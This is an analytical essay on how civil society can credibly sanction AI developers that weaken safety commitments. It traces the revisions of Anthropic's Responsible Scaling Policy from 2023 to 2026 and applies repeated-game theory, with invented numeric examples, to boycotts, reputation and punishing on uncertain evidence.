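# Credible sanctions civil society can impose on AI developers that break commitments

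## What AI developers promised and what they have taken back

AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced general-purpose AI models, have made public promises about safety since 2023. They have said they will test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft, and some have said they will stop building if they cannot go on safely. A commitment is a public statement that a developer will or will not do a stated thing, whether or not any law enforces it. Most of these commitments are not enforced by any law. When a developer weakens or drops one of those, any penalty has to come from civil society, meaning people and organisations outside both the state and the company's management, such as campaign groups, customers, unions, universities and voters. A sanction is a penalty they deliberately impose in response. Which sanctions they can justify depends a good deal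 on what the developer promised and how it weakened or dropped the promise.

### Three layers of commitment

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They promised to test models before release, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run), let outsiders report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The wording was general. Two months later, in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the measures for its existing models overlapped substantially with its White House commitments, which suggests that the commitments required little that a careful developer was not already doing.

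The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Each company promised to publish a plan for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to state in it the point at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Because each company sets its own threshold, how strict the commitment is depends on the plan that company writes.

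Those plans are the developers' safety frameworks, which contain most of the detail. A safety framework names the dangers a developer tests for and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count eleven companies that have adopted similar documents since Anthropic did. The frameworks overlap with developers' other commitments. Anthropic noted in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that the policy also helped to satisfy its White House and Seoul commitments. Deleting a commitment from a framework does not cancel a developer's signature in Seoul, so critics may have a second text to cite.

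California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act now call on developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Anthropic addresses these requirements in public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

### Four ways a promise fails

An open breach is conduct that contradicts a commitment still in force. For example, Anthropic would have openly breached its 2023 policy if it had trained a model past a danger threshold before the promised security was ready. In real cases, people often dispute whether the developer ever made the promise. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts an assurance that Anthropic would not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities with the company's announcement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed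 competitors' models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remembers the same assurance. He concedes that Anthropic may never strictly have given it, but faults the company for leaving people with the impression that it had.

Late compliance means keeping a promise after it would have been most useful, as when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. Reinterpretation means reading unclear wording in one's own favour, which critics accused OpenAI of doing when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Withdrawal means openly removing or weakening a commitment before it binds, as Google did in February 2025 when it revised its AI principles to drop a pledge not to build weapons.

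When a company rewrites an ambiguous clause, it can call the change a clarification while its critics call it a withdrawal, and both may be partly right.

### The pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a change log of its framework, so readers can follow a promise from version to version.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a degree of dangerous capability with the security and release measures it required. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 would cover a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate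 without help.

Anthropic promised to test its models for the next level after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, training effort adjusted for better methods), and also every three months. It set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin, to give warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered them before the measures for the next level were ready, training would stop until they were. The general rule, in bold type on the second page, committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, or hold back their release, if its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic also promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause.

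In a footnote, the policy also ruled out counting other companies' language models when judging how much risk a Claude model added, because doing so would invite a race to the bottom. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the pause as perhaps the most notable part of a policy that the company was adopting unilaterally.

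Thirteen months later, Anthropic widened the exception. In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024, the company repeated that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But under footnote 18, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that the risk Anthropic added would then be small. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including its own share, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate. The exception still depended on another developer's conduct, but that developer no longer had to be anything like a rogue state.

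The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records two smaller changes from 2025. On 31 March the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models of the level below, saying that capabilities do not come grouped in neat steps. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had covered theft by employees and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level came mostly from users getting round a model's restrictions, and hardly at all from the few employees able to steal one. That argument is reasonable, but the company made it just as the standard was about to apply, in the same month that it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards.

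### Version 3.0 and the reasons for it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) splits what used to be one set of requirements into two columns. The first lists the company's own plans, which include keeping protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3. The second lists recommendations for the whole industry, about which Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which the old policy required at higher levels, is now in the second column.

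In place of the old rule, the company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself against and says are not hard commitments. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers released models, along with internal models that add significant risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify continuing. An outside reviewer must examine a report if its models could dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information.

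Some promises to delay survive in an appendix about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at that level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
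| A competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the case the 2023 policy was about, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic partly addressed this case on 2 April 2026 by adding, in version 3.1, that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover.

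Anthropic (2026) gave the company's reasons in a post on the same day as version 3.0. It credited the old policy with real gains, notably better filters against weapons-related requests, but described three difficulties. First, the company's tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also ambiguous. Second, governments had acted slowly, and political priorities had shifted toward competitiveness. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. On this point, the post quoted the research organisation RAND, which had called its own highest grade of security for model weights "currently not possible".

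These rested on an argument about collective action. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. How much this excuses depends on whether the company's absence from the front of the field would make things worse, which the company is badly placed to predict impartially.

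Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post in his own name, that the change was primarily meant to fix design flaws and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. The flaw he described in most detail was that the old rules would have forced a unilateral pause if a model was found to have crossed one of the higher thresholds, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. If he is right, the severity of the promise was undermining the honesty of the measurements that were supposed to trigger it.

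### Broken promise or permitted revision

Defenders of the change can point out that Anthropic said from the first version that it would update the policy. The board of directors would approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Karnofsky adds that METR, the non-profit that first proposed policies of this type, suggested in 2023 that developers leave themselves an exit in case reckless rivals pressed ahead, and that he had always thought of the original policy as a first draft. Anthropic also made the change publicly, before it reached the levels at which the old requirements would have been hardest to meet, and without lowering protections already in place.

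The policy's text also supports the critics. In version 1.0, Anthropic told readers to expect mostly incremental updates, such as a new level or modified tests, and reserved any "substantial loosening" for the extreme emergency. It left out METR's broader exit clause. It added an exit clause of its own in 2024 but did not use it. In version 3.0, the company wrote that the situation it feared, a cautious developer pausing while others went ahead, had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky replies that waiting to invoke the clause would have taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment at the last moment without consequence. He thought an early revision on principle was the better signal.

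Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, reported that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Mowshowitz reproduces an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered a critic's doubts about when the company would pause by quoting the bold sentence from page two, and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger replied that he had only defended the clarity of the lines and had never said that Anthropic would not move them. Habryka's rejoinder, which is hard to rebut, is that a company that can change the condition whenever it likes has not made clear when it would pause, because the condition that matters is whether its leaders still want to.

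It is less certain whether anyone relied on the promise. One commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied any U-turn. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes that much of the 2023 text and many staff statements had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those at fault.

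Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They reasoned that Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and that admitting this was better than keeping a promise it would not honour. They still criticised the company for letting people think the pause was binding, and worried that other developers would copy the retreat but not the added reporting.

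As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic followed its amendment procedure, but it probably broke an expectation that it had encouraged and profited from. Version 2.0 had already weakened the promise, so the change in February 2026 was smaller than the headlines implied, though the total change since 2023 was large.

### Why an open withdrawal is awkward to punish

Anyone considering a sanction could easily track the change to the pause commitment, because Anthropic announced it, dated it and published the old text alongside the new. A breach of the original promise would have been much harder to detect, since Anthropic might have continued a training run in private while its security work lagged.

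If outsiders had caught Anthropic training a model in violation of a rule still in force, few people would have disputed that it had done wrong. But a withdrawal comes with a procedure, reasons and respectable defenders, so people who might join in a sanction disagree about whether there is anything to punish. Karnofsky asked readers to judge revisions purely on their merits, with no presumption against loosening, and said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat it as untouchable. Mowshowitz disagreed. He wrote that public anger at a broken commitment was "exactly the enforcement mechanism", and that removing commitments because people get angry when companies break them defeats the purpose of having them.

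Critics also had little to demand through a sanction. A boycott or protest usually seeks a change of conduct that would end the pressure, but even the angriest critics did not want the obvious one, which was for Anthropic to honour the old policy because it had promised to. Habryka thought Anthropic should answer for breaking its word, but he also thought the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was correct. He wanted the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because of the old policy, since a firm that stopped for that reason would merely look as if it had sabotaged itself. According to Mowshowitz, essentially nobody was asking Anthropic to honour the pause just because it had promised to.

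Critics could refuse to believe a company's promises. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was "committed" under the new policy to assessing the risks of internal models, Habryka objected to the verb and proposed "intending" instead. Critics lose almost nothing by refusing to use the word, but their refusal hurts the company only if employees, customers or legislators had been giving it credit for its promises and would now give it less.

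## When a threat to punish is believable

Unlike disbelief, most sanctions also hurt the people who impose them. A customer who leaves has to find another product, and an engineer who resigns gives up a salary. Once the developer has broken its promise, these people may decide that punishing it would not undo the damage and would only add to their own losses. A developer that foresees this can ignore the threat. A threat is credible when the developer expects its critics to carry it out because, once the promise is broken, they would rather do so than do nothing.

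Game theorists have studied what makes a threat to punish believable since the 1960s, mostly with companies in mind, such as cartel members who cheat on one another and chain stores that try to deter rivals. Much of what they found applies to an AI developer facing a single customer or campaign group that can see what the developer does, but large groups with incomplete information face further difficulties.

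### Why repetition matters

Suppose two parties each choose between cooperating and cheating. For a developer, cooperating might mean keeping a safety promise, and for a customer it might mean buying on trust. In the version of this game in Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), each party gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −1. If they meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

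In a repeated game the same parties keep meeting, so how one party acts now affects how the other treats it later. Each can follow a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until the other cheats and cheating from then on. A party that cheats gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, while one that cooperates gets 2 every round. The better choice depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next round relative to this one. Getting 2 every round has a present value of 2/(1−δ), which is at least 3 when δ is one third or more, so only parties with a lower δ cheat immediately.

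The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that parties who are patient enough can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version in which the parties discount the future and would actually carry out the punishments they threaten. This version always holds for two parties but needs an extra technical condition for more than two.

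Repeated dealings can sustain bad outcomes as well as good ones. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) describes an endless game between a company and its potential challengers that has infinitely many equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone. These range from one where the company would punish every challenger, so nobody challenges it, to one where it never punishes and everyone does. Repetition therefore lets outsiders enforce a promise, but whether they do depends heavily on what each side expects of the other. A developer that has seen several withdrawals go unpunished may reasonably expect the next one to go unpunished too.

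### Threats that nobody would carry out

Some threats work only if nobody tests them. Suppose a company that relies on a developer's model for all its customer service threatens to shut that service down for good if the developer drops a safety promise. If the developer believes the threat, it keeps the promise and the company never has to act. But if the developer drops the promise anyway, the company will not follow through, because doing so would ruin it. The developer can work this out in advance, so it has little reason to believe the threat.

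According to the economics reference site Econlib, Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard in 1965, called subgame perfection, which excludes such empty threats. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each party's plan is its best choice from every point the game could reach, including the points that the threats are supposed to prevent. A threat therefore meets the standard only if the punisher would want to carry it out after the breach, when deterrence has already failed.

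It is not obvious why anyone would punish a cheater if doing so also hurts the punisher. In the arrangement Fudenberg and Maskin describe, a party that fails to punish a cheater becomes the next target, as does anyone who fails to punish that party, and so on without end. This could work in a cartel, whose members watch each other's prices and can retaliate, but it fits civil society badly. If a customer quietly keeps a subscription during a boycott, other customers will probably never know, and they could do little about it if they did. Friends or colleagues might disapprove, which gives the customer some reason to take part, but outsiders mostly need their own reasons to punish.

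A sanction must harm the developer more than the breach benefits it, and the people imposing it must prefer going ahead to backing down.

### What the developer stands to lose

Economists who study ordinary trade worked out an early form of the first condition. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) concluded that a company will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces only if breaking it would lose the company more in future profit than it would gain. For that to hold, they argued, the company's price must be far enough above its recoverable costs.

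For an AI developer the condition is:

G ≤ q · s · L · (1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ)

Here G is the gain from breaking the promise, in today's money, q is the chance that outsiders establish the breach, and s is the chance that a sanction follows once they have. L is the developer's loss per quarter, starting in the quarter of the breach, T is the number of quarters the sanction lasts, and δ is now the developer's quarterly discount factor. The fraction at the end adds up the discounted losses, L + δL + δ²L and so on for T quarters, which come to L(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ). If the sanction is permanent, this becomes L/(1 − δ).

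Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer would gain $500 million by releasing a model without the tests it had promised to run. Outsiders have an 80% chance of proving that it skipped them, and if they do, there is a 50% chance that a sanction follows. The overall chance of punishment is therefore 40%, so to deter the developer, the punishment must cost it at least $1,250 million in present value, two and a half times the gain. The table gives the loss per quarter that would be enough.

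| Quarterly discount factor | Sanction lasting one year | Permanent sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | $322m | $25m |
| 0.9 | $363m | $125m |
| 0.5 | $667m | $625m |

The top row roughly describes a company that discounts the future by 8% a year, as it might when deciding whether to build a warehouse. A developer might discount much faster because it doubts that today's customers and critics will matter for long. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that events will make a sanction irrelevant, δ is about 0.9 even before accounting for interest, and the developer is in effect looking ahead ten quarters on average. A company that expects one developer to win the race for advanced AI within months might have a δ near 0.5, or an average horizon of two quarters.

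A permanent sanction loses most of its advantage over a one-year sanction as the developer becomes less patient. At a quarterly discount factor of 0.98, a permanent loss of $25 million a quarter deters as well as a one-year loss of $322 million a quarter. At 0.5, the permanent loss per quarter has to be almost as large as the one-year loss to deter equally well, because the developer gives little weight to losses after the first year.

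Delay has a similar effect. If critics take two quarters to organise, the developer discounts every loss by two further quarters. At a discount factor of 0.9, the permanent sanction must then cost the developer about $154 million a quarter instead of $125 million, which is probably manageable. At 0.5, it must cost $2.5 billion a quarter instead of $625 million.

Critics can make up for a milder sanction by keeping it going longer, within limits. With δ at 0.9, a sanction costing the developer $200 million a quarter would have to last ten quarters to offset the gain. One costing less than $125 million a quarter would never offset it, however long it lasted.

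An open withdrawal, such as Anthropic's, raises q to 1 but lowers s, because critics disagree about whether to punish it. In the invented example, if q is 1 and s is 0.25, a permanent sanction has to cost $200 million a quarter, more than for the hidden breach.

L is easy to overestimate because Klein and Leffler's reasoning is about lost profit, which can be much smaller than lost sales. If a developer serves a customer at a loss to gain market share, that customer's departure saves it money in the short run, though it may still care about the lost share. A developer that is short of computing capacity can resell what a departing customer frees up, in which case the sanction does it little harm beyond embarrassment.

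### What the punisher must be willing to pay

The second condition is about the punisher at the moment of decision, after the breach:

c ≤ b + p · V

A punisher's cost of taking part is c. The private benefit, b, includes the satisfaction of acting on principle and whatever the punisher gets from a good substitute. The chance that this punisher's participation decides whether the developer restores the promise is p, and restored compliance is worth V to the punisher.

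In another example with invented numbers, a consumer pays $20 a month for a chatbot, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Switching takes an evening, which the consumer values at $15. The satisfaction of leaving a company that broke its word is worth $25. The consumer values restored compliance at $1,000, but the chance that this one cancellation is decisive is perhaps one in a million, so it adds only a tenth of a cent to the benefit of leaving. The consumer leaves, almost entirely because of the satisfaction and the easy substitute.

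Suppose a firm has built its claims processing around the developer's model, and switching would cost $2 million in rewritten software and repeated testing. Its staff and customers would approve of the switch, which the firm values at $100,000. Because it is a large account, its leaving would have a 1% chance of making the developer comply again. The firm values restored compliance at $5 million, so that chance is worth $50,000. The total benefit of leaving is $150,000, far less than the cost, so the firm stays. It would leave only if its chance of being decisive were 38% or more. Its threat to leave is therefore not believable, even though it cares far more about the outcome than the consumer does.

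The firm's cost of switching can change, however. If it plans to rebuild the system in two years anyway, the extra cost of choosing another supplier then could fall below $150,000, and a threat that was empty in the middle of the contract would become credible. A firm that designs its software so that it can swap one model for another can make a credible threat at any time, even if it chose that design only to avoid depending on one supplier.

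The two conditions are connected because s, in the developer's condition, is the developer's estimate of whether the punisher's condition will hold. Critics often try to raise s by declaring how angry they are, but lowering c where the developer can see it would usually be more effective. A customer could do this by stating publicly that it has tested a rival's model and found it adequate.

The customers who can leave a developer most easily are often the ones who individually matter least to it, while the customers it most needs to keep often find it hard to leave. But a very large customer with a good alternative is a serious threat, and thousands of small ones leaving together can be as well, although p is then tiny for each of them and they have to act mainly for the sake of b.

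### Why harsh punishments get called off

Someone willing to start a punishment may not be willing to continue it. If a boycott leaves both the developer and the customer worse off, for example, the developer can offer a vague apology and a discount, and the customer has good reason to accept. If both expect this from the start, the threat of a boycott is not very credible.

Farrell and Maskin built a theory around this objection. In the game described earlier, a trigger strategy leaves both parties with 0 after one cheats, although both could get 2 by cooperating again. Subgame perfection allows this because neither can gain by returning to cooperation alone, but the two can talk. Farrell and Maskin argue that if the parties believed cooperation was possible before the breach, they are unlikely to give it up forever because one of them cheated once. They ask which threats survive when the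 parties can renegotiate. At a minimum, no stage of a plan can leave both parties worse off than another stage of the same plan, because they would agree to skip to the better one.

However, some punishments benefit the punisher. In the same game, the offender can make amends by cooperating for one round while the injured party cheats. The offender gets −1 and the injured party gets 3, after which both return to cooperating and get 2 each. The injured party has no reason to end the punishment early, since it gets more during the punishment than from cooperation. The offender accepts because refusing would only restart the punishment. One round is enough to deter cheating as long as δ is at least one third, the same patience that the harsher trigger strategy requires.

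For two companies that compete on price, however, Farrell and Maskin calculate that an arrangement maximising their joint profit survives renegotiation only if each company gets at least almost a third of that profit. A company with a smaller share has little to lose, and the other company cannot push its profit lower without cutting prices so far that both suffer. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found an error in one step of the original proofs and replaced that step with one that requires slightly stronger conditions, so the general approach still stands.

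Civil society's most durable sanctions are therefore the ones the punisher would not mind continuing. A customer who has moved to an equally good rival is under no pressure to return, whereas a firm that has stopped using a tool its staff need is under pressure every day to resume, and the developer knows it only has to wait. If a sanction must hurt the punishers, it helps to demand something that would compensate them, such as outside access to test results, so that ending the sanction early means giving up a benefit.

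One possible way around the problem is to let any party insist on returning to the rule the parties originally agreed. Farrell and Maskin report that De Marzo (1988) made this assumption and that, for a class of two-party games, patient parties could then sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than its guaranteed minimum. A campaign that publishes in advance the conditions for starting and ending a boycott may get some of this effect, because members who want to settle early then have to argue against a text they signed. It is hard to say how strong the effect is in practice, and the mathematical result does not ensure that anyone will respect the text.

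### Short and severe penalties

Another weakness of trigger strategies is that a permanent punishment gives the offender no reason to put things right. In *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986), Dilip Abreu considered companies that collude to limit output. He found that the best punishment treating all members alike has two phases, which he called the stick and the carrot. The companies first take heavy losses, then return to the most profitable arrangement that the same threat can sustain. In passages reproduced in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), he shows that this temporary punishment is more severe than a permanent return to ordinary competition.

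The lecture notes on cartels in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* give a simple example of a believable threat. If any member produces too much, every member floods the market in the next round and the price drops to zero. If they all take part, the cartel resumes in the round after. If any member holds back, whether the original cheat or one of the punishers, they repeat the flood until everyone takes part. Each member accepts one terrible round because cooperation resumes right after it, and refusing would only delay that.

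*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that the parties need only one punishment for each player, whatever that player did, so they do not have to "make the punishment fit the crime". If the offender resists, the others restart the same punishment from the beginning. A campaign can therefore prepare one penalty with clear terms instead of designing a new one for each kind of breach. People may see this as unfair, though, and supporters will not back a penalty they think excessive for a late safety report.

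Two features of Abreu's scheme carry over less easily. The cartel can impose enormous losses because its members can ruin the whole market, whereas outsiders can generally withdraw only what they contribute. In the earlier example, with δ at 0.9, a penalty lasting one quarter would have to cost the developer $1,250 million, ten times the quarterly cost of a permanent sanction. Few groups of customers could manage that. Flooding the market also hurts the punishers, so it is the kind of punishment that Farrell and Maskin expect the parties to skip by mutual agreement.

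The promise to end a sanction is more useful than the threat to impose it. If customers say they will return when the developer publishes the missing report and lets an outside reviewer check it, the developer gains by complying, and the customers can see an end to their inconvenience. But the sanction has to continue until the developer has lost more than it gained by breaking its promise, even if it apologises on the first day. A developer that makes $500 million by breaking a promise, and loses less than that in a one-month boycott before restoring it, still profits.

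### A reputation for carrying out threats

The discussion so far covers a punisher weighing one breach by one developer. A group that expects to face many offenders has another reason to carry out its threats, because each target watches how it treated the others.

Selten doubted that this motive could stand up to strict logic. He imagined a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. A price war never pays for itself in that town, but fighting in the first few towns seems sensible if it frightens off rivals in the rest. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives the chain twenty towns. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten, so it shares. Everybody knows this, so a fight in the nineteenth town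 cannot change what happens in the twentieth, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning works backwards to the first town, so the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox and expected well-informed people not to follow the reasoning.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) explains why a chain store might be right to fight new rivals with price wars. It drops the assumption that rivals know exactly what the chain wants. Suppose they think there is a small chance that it enjoys price wars. If it ever shares a market, they learn that it does not, and every later rival moves in. So even a chain that hates price wars fights early on, and because rivals expect this, they stay away.

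The required doubt is small when many towns remain. Suppose a rival would gain half a unit by opening a shop unopposed and lose half a unit in a price war. It stays out if it thinks the chance of a war is at least one half. In the last town, only a chain that enjoys fighting would fight, so the rival must see at least a 50% chance that it is facing such a chain. With two towns left, a chain that dislikes fighting will sometimes fight to protect its reputation, so a 25% chance is enough. The required chance halves with each additional town, and with ten towns left it is about one in a thousand.

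The same logic applies to a campaign group if the towns are companies tempted to break their promises and the price war is an expensive campaign. Animal welfare groups that pursued one food company after another over eggs are an example. The logic also helps explain why a reputation for being slightly unreasonable can help a group. If companies suspect that it enjoys a fight, it may need to fight less often than a group known to weigh its costs carefully.

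Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of doubt, in which rivals suspect that the company might simply follow a rule of always fighting. They assumed that each rival can earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would by entering unopposed. If rivals initially think there is about a one in a thousand chance that the company follows this rule, at most four will ever enter against a company that always fights, however many markets it has. If they think the chance is only one in a million, the limit is nine. So a group that always follows through might need to run only a few campaigns before companies stop testing it, although this limit depends on rivals seeing every earlier fight and interpreting it correctly.

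Patience matters for the punisher as well. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain store loses 1 by fighting a rival and earns a in each town that rivals leave alone. If the chain's discount factor from one town to the next is below 1/(a+1), or one third when a is 2, a chain that dislikes price wars gives in at the first challenge. Milgrom and Roberts add that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often. Threats from a permanent organisation with staff and a list of future targets are therefore more believable than threats from a group that forms over one scandal, even if that group is angrier.

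Although only a few companies build the most advanced models, a group could build its reputation by responding to one developer's broken promises again and again. Kreps and Wilson found that in their basic model, it makes no difference whether a chain store meets many rivals once each or the same rival many times.

But a developer that faces repeated demands has a reputation to protect as well. In Kreps and Wilson's model of a dispute where each side doubts the other, the result resembles a game of chicken. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, and both take losses that neither would accept in a single dispute. A developer may refuse a minor concession because it fears that conceding once will invite more demands. Critics may do better to make the concession look like a one-off, for example by asking for something the developer has already said it will do.

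### When the end seems near

The backward reasoning in the chain store example also applies to repeated dealings with a known last round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that if two parties know exactly when their dealings will end, strict logic implies that they will cheat in every round, although experiments and experience suggest that people often cooperate anyway when the end is far off. An uncertain end is less damaging because there is no known last round to reason backward from, though it makes deterrence harder, as a lower discount factor would.

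AI developers probably face an uncertain end of this kind. Nobody knows when the race will end, or whether it will have a clear end, but a developer that thinks it could end soon has less reason to fear losing customers three years from now. A campaign group that works only on AI and shares this view has less reason to spend resources on a fight now, because it will have fewer chances to use the reputation it gains. The belief that the race could end soon therefore makes both conditions harder to meet.

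A group that also campaigns against banks, clothing brands or food companies might carry out a threat against an AI developer that an AI specialist would abandon. If it backs down, its other targets will notice, and it will need its reputation with them long after the AI race is decided. Its threat would therefore remain believable, but to deter a developer focused on the short term, the punishment would still have to do most of its damage in the first few months.

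## Seeing a breach and acting on it together

The two conditions for a credible threat reduce uncertain evidence to a single number, the chance that outsiders establish a breach, and consider only one punisher at a time. But outsiders sometimes accuse a developer that has kept its word, and a sanction big enough to hurt a large company usually needs many people, each of whom would rather someone else bore the burden.

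### Punishing on uncertain evidence

Economists first studied the problem of uncertain evidence in cartels. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) considered companies that agree to limit output but cannot see how much the others produce. The companies see only the market price, which falls both when one of them overproduces and when demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period before resuming the cartel.

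A company tempted to overproduce must weigh the extra profit against a higher risk of setting off a price war. With a suitable trigger price, nobody cheats, but price wars still break out because demand is sometimes weak. Green and Porter give an example with figures close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. In any normal week the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger, so a ten-week price war starts about once a year.

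Every member can work out that nobody cheated, but they fight anyway. If they overlooked low prices whenever the others were probably innocent, members could overproduce without risk and would start doing so.

Outsiders watching an AI developer have a similar problem. If they wait for complete proof, a careful cheat escapes, and if they act on suspicion, they will sometimes punish a developer that kept its promise. Let f be the chance of such a false accusation, and P the present value of everything the sanction costs the developer. The gain G, the chance of detection q and the chance of a sanction s are as before. Since keeping the promise no longer guarantees safety from punishment, only the difference between q and f deters:

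G ≤ (q − f) · s · P

In the earlier invented example, a developer stood to gain $500 million, q was 80% and s was 50%, so the sanction had to cost $1.25 billion. If critics also accuse honest developers 30% of the time, the sanction has to cost $2 billion.

Suppose the critics insist on stronger evidence, so that they catch only 40% of breaches but wrongly accuse only 2% of honest developers. The sanction needed to deter a breach rises to about $2,630 million, so on these numbers the looser standard deters better, even though it wrongly accuses almost one in three honest developers. But people who have seen an accusation proved false may be less willing to join the next campaign. If the stricter standard raised s to 70%, a sanction of about $1,880 million would be enough, and that standard would be both fairer and more effective.

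In Green and Porter's model, cartel members cannot single out a suspect, so their price wars hurt all of them. Critics can target one developer, but they could still borrow the cartel's public trigger by tying a sanction to something anyone can check, such as an AI model that has been on sale for thirty days without its promised safety report. By the cartel's logic, critics should usually go ahead even if the developer has a decent excuse, because a deadline that gives way to every plausible excuse will not deter anyone.

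### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the 2023 White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered the questions for all 16 companies that signed, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

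A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it therefore scores the same as one that leaves them exposed, and companies have legitimate reasons to keep quiet about security. Other scores are probably too generous. For example, companies that make no audio or images earned full marks for watermarking them. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%. Two people guessing would have agreed on about half, so the scores depend a good deal on interpretation, which the researchers attribute partly to vague wording in the commitments.

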